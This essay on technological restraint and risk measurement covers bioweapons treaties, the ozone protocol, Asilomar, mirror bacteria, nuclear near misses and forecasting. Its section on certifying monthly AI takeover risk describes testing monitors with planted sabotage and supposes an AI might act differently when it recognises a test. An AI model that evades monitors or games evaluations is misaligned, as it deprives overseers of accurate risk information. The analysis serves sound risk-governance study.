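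Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group works by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. It failed to agree on a final report in December 2025, according to Richard Guthrie of the monitoring service CBW Events, and continued into 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) says most delegations broadly support the draft, while Iran and Russia have raised objections. In an old dispute over trade, some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want the final word on sales that might help someone build a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this issue as still deeply contested.

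By late August the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Only five working days remained, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

The world is further from verification than the figure of 93.5% suggests. Agreement on each passage lapses if the delegates cannot agree on the whole. Even a complete agreement would create one body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a group to discuss verification. In August the delegates were still arguing about whether that group could consider legally binding measures. The chair also warned that some decisions might have to wait for the 2032 review conference unless the 2027 conference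 could put them into effect at once.

CBW Events nevertheless credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming as widespread as many people feared. Most governments may never have wanted them anyway, because they act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own population. But the Soviet government thought them worth an enormous secret effort even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, which suggests that they do have military value. The convention may well have discouraged countries that were only mildly tempted, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which was the most determined, and nobody can be sure how many others have cheated since.

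### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but manufacturers disputed the science and other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

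The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed industrialised countries to halving their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments signed it before scientists had confirmed what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. They also made it easy to tighten by letting a large majority of members vote for deeper cuts in chemicals it already covers, which then bind every member without a new treaty. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund to help them switch.

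Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the protocol. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

Profit normally makes a technology harder to restrain, but it came to favour limits on CFCs. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in the mid-1980s, when limits looked likely. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont supported international limits partly because it expected to earn more from new chemicals than from CFCs, which had become a cheap commodity. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave more credit to scientists and diplomats, and stressed that many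 uses of CFCs still had no adequate substitute when governments signed the agreement.

The two accounts are largely compatible. Companies had good reason to believe that substitutes were possible, but they did not spend heavily on them until they expected regulation. Someone judging the prospects in 1980 by the substitutes then on sale would have been too pessimistic. Some of the first replacements still destroyed a little ozone, and others turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to cut in 2016.

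Verification was unusually easy because CFCs mix into the air everyone shares. Scientists had been tracking them from a network of stations since the 1970s, without needing any government's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

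Even so, recovery is slow. CFC-11 lasts about fifty years in the atmosphere on average, so if all emissions stopped today, about 37% (e^(−1)) of it would remain in fifty years. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. In a simulation that Paul Newman and colleagues published in 2009, a world without the protocol lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

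### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that normally lives in the human gut. Other biologists were alarmed, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

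The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside them, and scientists would keep putting off the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only scientists funded by the NIH, but that included most of the field in America. ORF Middle East notes that Asilomar also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, as experiments suggested the danger was smaller than people feared.

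This restraint was easy to organise because only a few laboratories had the skills, most of them depended on public money, and anyone who broke the pause would have lost the respect of colleagues. The scientists also gave up little by pausing, since they were waiting for permission to carry on.

Some critics think Asilomar was too timid and others think it was unnecessary. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists kept control of the rules by limiting the discussion to laboratory safety, where they were the experts. They left out biological weapons. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was starting to apply the same techniques to weapons. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm was a mistake. Asilomar shows that scientists will pause briefly when they are unsure of a danger. The danger turned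 out to be small, so Asilomar gives no evidence about whether they would give up a field they valued.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Mirror bacteria pose a harder and more recent test. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds DNA from right-handed components and proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Evolution could not produce one, because it would have to reverse everything at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

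In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to make mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* argues that immune systems recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins are hard to cut into the pieces that immune cells respond to, and that they do not reliably lead to antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. A mirror bacterium could still live on nutrients that have no handedness, as *E. coli* can in the laboratory. If it got into a person through a small wound, it might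 multiply unchecked, as it might in many animals and plants.

The group does not think Asilomar's solution would work this time. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but it might evolve to live without the nutrient, or another laboratory could remove the safeguard. Antibiotics could protect some people but not whole ecosystems. The step risk therefore lies in making the first mirror bacterium, and Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that rules have to come before then. They expect few reliable warning signs and think it may be impossible to prevent harm once the organism exists.

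Not everyone accepts the danger. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington told Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would compete very badly with ordinary ones and probably not survive well. British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect normal cells, as KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment without making a mirror bacterium. But the case for restraint doesn't require certainty, because forgoing mirror bacteria would sacrifice so little. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says their main benefit would be a cheap way to manufacture mirror molecules for medicines, and that chemists could probably make enough of these without bacteria.

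The response to mirror life has been quick but mostly voluntary. According to an article in Think Global Health, no scientist was known to be still trying to create it. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and ECOticias names the Sloan Foundation as one of them. Britain's main public funding body has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists discussed the problem in Paris in June 2025, and many felt that self-regulation would not be enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear red lines and a global forum to draw them up. Meetings continued in Singapore in September. No international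 treaty yet bans making a mirror bacterium.

The remaining disagreement is about where research should stop. Mirror molecules are useful and cannot reproduce, so hardly anyone wants to ban them. Adamala and colleagues would block a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, while WHO reports that some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a cell build its own mirror proteins. Stopping earlier leaves more room for error but rules out more useful research. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) describes a debate in which Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines over a sweeping framework. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* also suggests that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders.

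Kalra and colleagues also worry that a government might pursue mirror life if it believed it could control the organisms as a weapon, or feared that another government was pursuing them. They therefore advise the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is trying to.

### What made restraint easier

How easily violations can be detected best explains the difference between the ozone agreement and the biological weapons agreement. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air, but a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory even from the inside. Chemical weapons fall in between, because inspectors can count old shells and watch people destroy them but cannot watch every company that handles chlorine.

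Restraint was easier in several of these cases because the technology had little added value, either working poorly as a weapon or doing a job that something else could do. This is encouraging for mirror bacteria and less so for technologies that promise great wealth or power. Profit alone doesn't always prevent restraint, though. CFCs were a large and useful business, and governments still eliminated nearly all of it once companies could sell something else. Having few producers also helped, as did having few laboratories in 1974.

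Grace argues that people restrain valuable technologies more often than they realise. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. Hardly any country pursues human genetic modification, although no treaty coordinates their decisions, and a Chinese scientist who edited babies' genes went to prison. Her list also shows that restraint can do harm. American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

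Progress can be slow without anyone choosing restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She takes this as evidence that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people think. A technology that nobody has built may also be merely neglected, in which case development can start as soon as someone takes an interest.

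### How long it took

The table below shows how many years it took to get from a public warning or first major use to a binding rule adopted by governments or funders, and from that rule to the later stages.

| Case | Warning to first binding rule | Rule to working verification | Rule to elimination or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 10 years (1915 to 1925) | 72 years (to 1997) | 98 years (to 2023), for declared stocks only |
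| Biological weapons | No clear date of warning; ban on possession in 1972 | None after 54 years | Unknown, because nobody can check |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 13 years (1974 to 1987) | None needed; scientists were already measuring CFCs in the air | About 53 years for most of the world (to 2040), 79 over Antarctica (to 2066) |
| Genetic engineering | 2 years (1974 to 1976) | No outside inspectors; universities' own committees checked | Not an aim; the NIH soon relaxed the rules |
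| Mirror-image bacteria | No treaty after 2 years | None | Nothing exists to eliminate |

For chemical weapons and ozone, agreeing on a first rule took about a decade, and completing the work takes half a century or more. Progress on nuclear weapons seems slower still. The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force 25 years after Hiroshima, and nuclear weapons have still not been eliminated.

The numbers depend heavily on which dates are chosen. If the chemical rule is the 1993 convention, verification took 4 years and elimination 30. If it is the 1899 declaration, the rule came 16 years before the first major use and failed completely. The American ban on CFC sprays came only 4 years after the warning, but it applied to only one country. Averaging the finished cases would also make restraint look faster than it is, because it would leave out the cases that are still unfinished.

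Five cases also can't show which conditions matter most. Detectability, military value, substitutes, the number of actors and profit all vary at once, so several explanations fit equally well. Researchers also chose these cases because they already knew something had happened in them. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, argued in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies have held back from a technology. Abandoned projects leave few traces, so it is easy to assume that people built everything they could.

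Failures of restraint are just as easy to leave out. The 1899 Hague conference that banned gas shells also agreed a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but governments later bombed cities on a vast scale. Doctors warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s. Alternatives existed and no military rival was involved, but companies could make money from leaded petrol, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

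## How could anyone tell that the risk had fallen?

Scientists can measure the ozone layer's recovery, but people can only infer the chance of a nuclear war or an AI takeover from other evidence, starting with the fact that neither has happened yet.

### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack has been the same, *r*, in every year since August 1945. The probability of 81 years without one is then (1 − *r*)^81, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/81, or 3.7%. This is the 95% upper bound on the annual chance, because at any higher rate, 81 years without an attack would happen less than 5% of the time.

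The record is therefore good evidence against a rate of 10% a year, but weak evidence for choosing between lower rates. The chance of 81 quiet years is 44% at a rate of 1% and 92% at a rate of 0.1%, so the evidence favours the lower rate by only about 2 to 1. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now be about 68% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 330 quiet years in total.

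A *fall* in the risk is even harder to detect. Suppose the rate was 1% a year during the Cold War, and we want to know whether it dropped to 0.1% when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The chance of the 35 quiet years since then was 97% if the rate dropped and 70% if it didn't, so they are hardly any evidence either way.

A long record puts a low upper limit on natural risks, but nuclear weapons have no such record. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war.

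### Would anyone be left to notice?

A record of survival may also mislead, because nobody is left to look back on a catastrophe that kills everyone. Survivors will always find that no such catastrophe has happened to them, however great the danger was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore underestimate the risk of events that could wipe them out. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had made a version of this claim in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life takes over four billion years to appear, its existence can't rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every thousand years, because observers would exist only in the regions that had escaped.

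*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that survivors can learn about the level of danger from their own history. They know that life has lasted a long time, which would be very unlikely if the danger were high. The opposing argument overlooks this evidence when it compares survivors to someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and so learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones.

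Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period and a 90% chance of killing everyone each time it erupts. Survivors will typically see one eruption in every 11 periods, so they seem certain to underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5. Suppose they look back on 22 periods and find two eruptions. Given that they survived, this count is about 15 times as likely if the chance per period is 1/2 as it is if the chance is 1/11. But surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Together, the count and their survival favour the lower chance by about 5,000 to 1, the same ratio that someone watching safely from Mars would get.

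Thomas assumes that people can reason about chances in the ordinary way, without considering how many observers each outcome would leave alive, and he accepts that this premise is controversial. But his central point seems right, because anyone who takes their own survival for granted is ignoring some of their evidence.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because many people would probably live through a nuclear war and remember it. The LessWrong post *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* mentions estimates that an all-out war would kill around 70% of the world's population. If every nuclear attack led to a war of that size, someone who rejected Thomas's argument and took their own survival for granted would still find that the 81 years favoured the lower rate, but by 1.3 to 1 instead of an already weak 2 to 1.

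### Near misses

False alarms are more common than wars, so they might reveal a danger before it leads to disaster. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) lists weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes among the things people have mistaken for signs of an attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at American warning centres showed a huge Soviet missile attack, because a training scenario had got into the live system. Interceptor aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently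 fooled the satellites.

*New Paper*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, mentions a later case. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian rocket carrying scientific instruments and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the operators. President Yeltsin activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike before his officers worked out that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

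Optimists point out that in each case somebody checked and nobody launched. The 1979 case supports them best, because independent sensors exposed the error as their designers intended. The 1983 case is more worrying, because so much depended on one officer's judgement. But there are too few cases to show how reliable the safeguards are. Five serious alarms would almost certainly all end safely if the chance of each leading to a launch were close to zero, but they would also all end safely about one time in twenty if that chance were 45%.

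Estimating the danger of each incident separately doesn't solve the problem. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a conversation in which the interviewer Julia Galef told Toby Ord that she would have given some near misses a 25% chance of ending in war, but that with enough such estimates, survival looks surprising. The chance of getting through eight such incidents would be only 10%. Ord agreed that this may mean the estimates are wrong, and said very little had been written on how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcome we know. *Nuclear war anthropics* points out that the same pattern would appear if wars left no one to observe them, because each estimate could be reasonable while the combined risk looked too high to survivors. Overestimated danger seems the simpler explanation, especially since a nuclear war would leave many observers.

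Some of the most frightening stories also have little evidence behind them. Wiblin and colleagues mention an American airman's claim that, during a false alarm in 1962, two men received orders to shoot a lieutenant if he kept refusing to abort the launch of his missile. Other veterans have disputed the airman's account.

### Adding up the ways it could happen

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident at a nuclear power station from the chances of the smaller failures that could cause it. A diagram called a fault tree shows how these failures combine. Engineers multiply the probabilities if an accident requires several independent failures, and add them if any one of several rare failures would be enough.

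Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree for inadvertent war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. A signal from one sensor system leads officers to investigate, and confirmation from a second system leads to a more serious conference. If the officers are highly confident, they brief the country's leader, who decides whether to launch. The leader might have half an hour if the apparent attack comes from another continent, but almost no time if it comes from a nearby submarine. The model assumes that in a crisis, each side may act on a warning from only one type of sensor.

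The median estimate was about 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The top of that range looks too high, because at 7% a year there would be only about a one in forty chance of the roughly 50 quiet years since 1975, when the model assumes the present warning systems came into use. But those years are little help in judging whether the true figure is nearer 0.9% or 0.02%.

The range is so wide partly because errors multiply. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a crisis each year, a 10% chance of a serious false alarm during it and a 10% chance that a leader then launches. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.02% a year. If each of the three figures is three times too low, the true chance is 27 times higher. Barrett and colleagues had some American data on false alarms from 1977 to 1983, but nobody has data on how often leaders launch when they wrongly believe they are under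 attack.

A fault tree also leaves out any route to war that its designers didn't think of. The National Academies warn that omitting a class of scenarios makes the estimated risk too low, and that accidents and misunderstandings can interact. Fault trees are therefore more useful for finding weak points than for producing a reliable estimate of total risk. Governments rarely use such methods in arms control. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, most arms control assessments rely on intuition and experience.

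### Asking forecasters

Another approach is to ask many well-informed people for their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were either experts in relevant fields or "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions. They made forecasts, explained their reasoning to each other and could earn money by persuading others.

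In a forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Their figures for a catastrophe were 20% and 9%. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* explains that the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. Four months of argument barely changed either group's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

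The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to worry more about existential risk. About half of the experts dropped out before the end. The wording of a question can also change the answers. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Experts who have thought about the question before are probably less easily influenced, but nobody knows how much less.

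The tournament's shorter-term forecasts give little indication of whose views on long-term risk to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

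Forecasts about nuclear war are just as hard to check. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The medians were 5% and 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. At either rate, the 81-year record without such a catastrophe would be likely. A 2005 survey found a median estimate of 20% for a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. None came, but that would happen four times out of five even if the estimate were correct.

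Medians can hide huge disagreements. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) asked 36 experts and forecasters how imaginary crises, each starting with 25 deaths, might escalate. For one crisis between the United States and China, their estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's figures implied a war after about 11 seconds, and another's implied a wait of over 2,000 times the age of the universe. The participants' area of expertise did not predict how dangerous they thought the crises were.

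The most recent risk survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), took place in May and June 2026. If AI develops slowly until 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that it will cause a catastrophe by 2100, using the same 10% definition. If it develops rapidly, so that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. A forecast of total risk therefore depends heavily on a forecast of AI progress, which goes out of date quickly. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted in April and May that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. One model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

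Asking the same people the same questions again would at least show whether their opinions had changed. But a lower estimate of the risk could mean that the world had become safer, that people had learned the risk had always been smaller than they thought, or that they had got used to the danger.

### Indicators that people can observe

Governments can observe things that should be related to the risk, even if they can't observe the risk itself. But all five indicators below could improve while the danger stayed the same.

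| Indicator | What people hope it shows | How it could improve without making the world safer |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | A war would do less damage | A smaller arsenal could still be large enough for a catastrophe, and war just as likely |
| Alert status | A mistake is less likely to end in a launch | Governments put missiles back on alert in a crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous |
| Inspections passed | A country is keeping its promise | The forbidden work moves to a site that inspectors don't visit |
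| Time to detect a violation | Others would have time to respond | New technology makes it equally quicker to build the weapon |
| Incidents reported | Safeguards fail less often | People stop reporting failures |

Smaller stockpiles might even make the first use of a weapon more likely. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* notes that deterrence depends on the fear that any nuclear use might escalate into a far larger war. A government that no longer feared this might be more willing to use a single bomb.

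Alert status is more directly connected to accidents. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, keeping forces at lower alert part of the time reduced the risk of inadvertent war, as did moving submarines further from the other country's borders. GCRI warns that someone would still have to check the effect on the risk of deliberate war. The Carnegie workshops also suggest watching for alerts early in a crisis. Although the participants disagreed, their figures implied that if a rival put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people had died by then.

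Passing an inspection is stronger evidence that a country is complying if a cheating country would probably have failed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating, and inspectors catch half of all cheating countries. A pass then lowers the chance that the country is cheating to about 11%. But if inspectors see only declared sites and any secret work would be elsewhere, even a hundred passes would leave the chance at 20%.

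How quickly inspectors need to detect a violation depends on how quickly a country can carry it out. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of bomb-ready material within about a month, but it estimates that a country could turn such material into bomb components within days or weeks. The agency could therefore meet its target and still discover the loss only after the components had been made.

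Incident reports are the hardest to interpret, since a rise in reports might only mean that people have become more honest. Even nuclear weapons lack a good baseline. Barrett and colleagues found little public data on how often false alarms had reached each stage of the warning process.

The best indicator would be a physical change that closes off a route to catastrophe and takes time to reverse. Storing warheads away from their missiles comes close to this, because a leader who believed a false alarm could not launch within minutes. But other governments would need to verify the storage, and it would protect much less against a war that developed over several weeks.

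### Certifying a monthly risk

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the American government regulate existential risk from AI directly. Outside assessors with as much access to each leading company as its own employees have would estimate the risk from its operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require each company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. The group considers this better in principle than limits on how companies use their computing power, which are easier to check but only loosely connected with danger.

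The 1% figure is only an example, and it assumes the same 18 months of full-speed development as Gan's model. The imagined assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and think regulation could reduce it to around 40% without letting China get ahead. A 40% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing that among three companies over 18 months gives about 0.95% per company per month.

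A monthly limit on risk does not control the total risk unless something also limits the number of months. If regulation slowed development so that it took three years, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would create a 66% chance of catastrophe. The limit would have to be stricter the longer the dangerous period lasted.

The AI Futures Project admits that even a 1% risk is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Engineers can measure how often an aircraft's parts fail and compare their calculations with the record of a worldwide fleet that flies tens of millions of hours a year, so nobody has to test an aircraft for a billion hours. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why and engineers correct the design, but an AI takeover would leave no opportunity to do this.

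Suppose the assessors certify that three companies each pose a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, but the true figure is 3%. A year without catastrophe would have a 70% chance of happening if the assessors were right and a 34% chance if they were wrong, so it would favour their figure by only 2 to 1. That is about as much as 81 years without a nuclear attack favours a 0.1% yearly risk over 1%. If the assessors were wrong, their mistake would have exposed the world to a 66% chance of catastrophe over the year.

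Averaging wouldn't remove the problem if assessors disagreed as widely as Carnegie's participants did, because the result could depend on the formula used. If three assessors estimated the risk at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%, the company would fail on the mean, which is 3.4%, but easily pass on the median, which is 0.1%.

Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. They might count a takeover from the point when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centres, or only after a billion deaths. The AI Futures Project prefers an early threshold but concedes that all the early ones are vague. It also expects companies to pressure assessors, and warns that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. An existing outside assessment, by the evaluation group METR, gives no numerical risk estimates.

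AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects using such probabilities altogether. There are no similar past events to count and no established theory for calculating the risk, so an assessor's precise-looking number may be little more than a guess.

Assessors could still measure some parts of the risk. For example, they could plant 300 acts of sabotage in a company's systems and see how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught them all, the assessors could be 95% confident that the miss rate for sabotage of that kind was below 1%. But an AI system might try something the assessors hadn't imagined, or behave differently when it recognised a test. Turning the miss rate into a probability of takeover would again require judgement.

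Such judgements would be more useful for comparisons. An assessor who consistently overestimated the danger might still be right that one company was safer than another, or that a company had become safer since last month. But the proposed rule depends on the absolute figure, and no known method can establish whether a company's existential risk is 1% a month or several times higher.

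## Could limits on who builds the technology make the world safe?

Governments might not need to measure a risk precisely if they could control who can create it. They have done this fairly well with nuclear weapons because bomb material is rare and hard to make, but a future technology might not require anything so hard to obtain.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since a technology cannot be uninvented. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

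Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. In that world, the physicist Leo Szilard would have seen the danger in 1933, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. Governments might have closed physics departments and later confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have destroyed cities anyway.

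The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

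He describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Vulnerability | Bostrom's imagined example | Who causes the devastation | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | A few malicious people among billions | Policing that stops them in time, in every country |
| Bad incentives for the powerful | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | States that expect their rivals to strike first | Global governance |
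| Bad incentives for everyone | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Millions of people who each do slight damage | Global governance, so that every state regulates |
| Hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | Well-meaning people who have missed something | Caution, by those who go first and by everyone after them |

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would do much to prevent mass destruction if it became easy. Suppose the number of malicious people it would take to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to a thousand, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of malicious people would then lower the chance of devastation by only about 10 percentage points, because a factor of two covers about 0.3 of the three tenfold steps. If the range ran from one to a million, the chance would fall by about 5 points.

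That leaves two general remedies, preventive policing and effective global governance. For policing, Bostrom pictures everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI flags suspicious behaviour to human officers. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He argues that governments would have to build such a system before they needed it, since a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction within days of the discovery behind it. They might keep the system on standby until it was needed. A global authority would have to be able to stop states from using a dangerous technology, and to force any unwilling state to police its own citizens.

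### Could the cure be the catastrophe?

Bostrom says almost nothing about the possible downsides of these powers, partly because he thinks they are already well known. He does acknowledge that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently bad ideology captured that government, political progress might end for good. He doesn't judge whether the remedies would be worth it.

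The objection is stronger than he allows, because his threshold for devastation is well below an existential catastrophe. Humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people, but not from a permanent tyranny. Suppose the two remedies would cut the chance of devastation this century from 40% to 4%, and that one devastation in ten would be beyond recovery. Existential risk from this source would fall from 4% to 0.4%. But if the remedies also brought a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, they would raise overall existential risk, even though they made devastation much less likely.

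Narrower limits carry less of this danger. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA for everyone, so nobody else would need their own machine. Most proposals for AI similarly focus on advanced computer chips. Because only a few factories can make these chips, limiting them might avoid the need to watch everyone on Earth.

### Would rivals hold back?

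Limits on AI need the consent of the companies and countries that lead the race. People often call this race a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Carlsmith thinks the real incentives could be more favorable than that.

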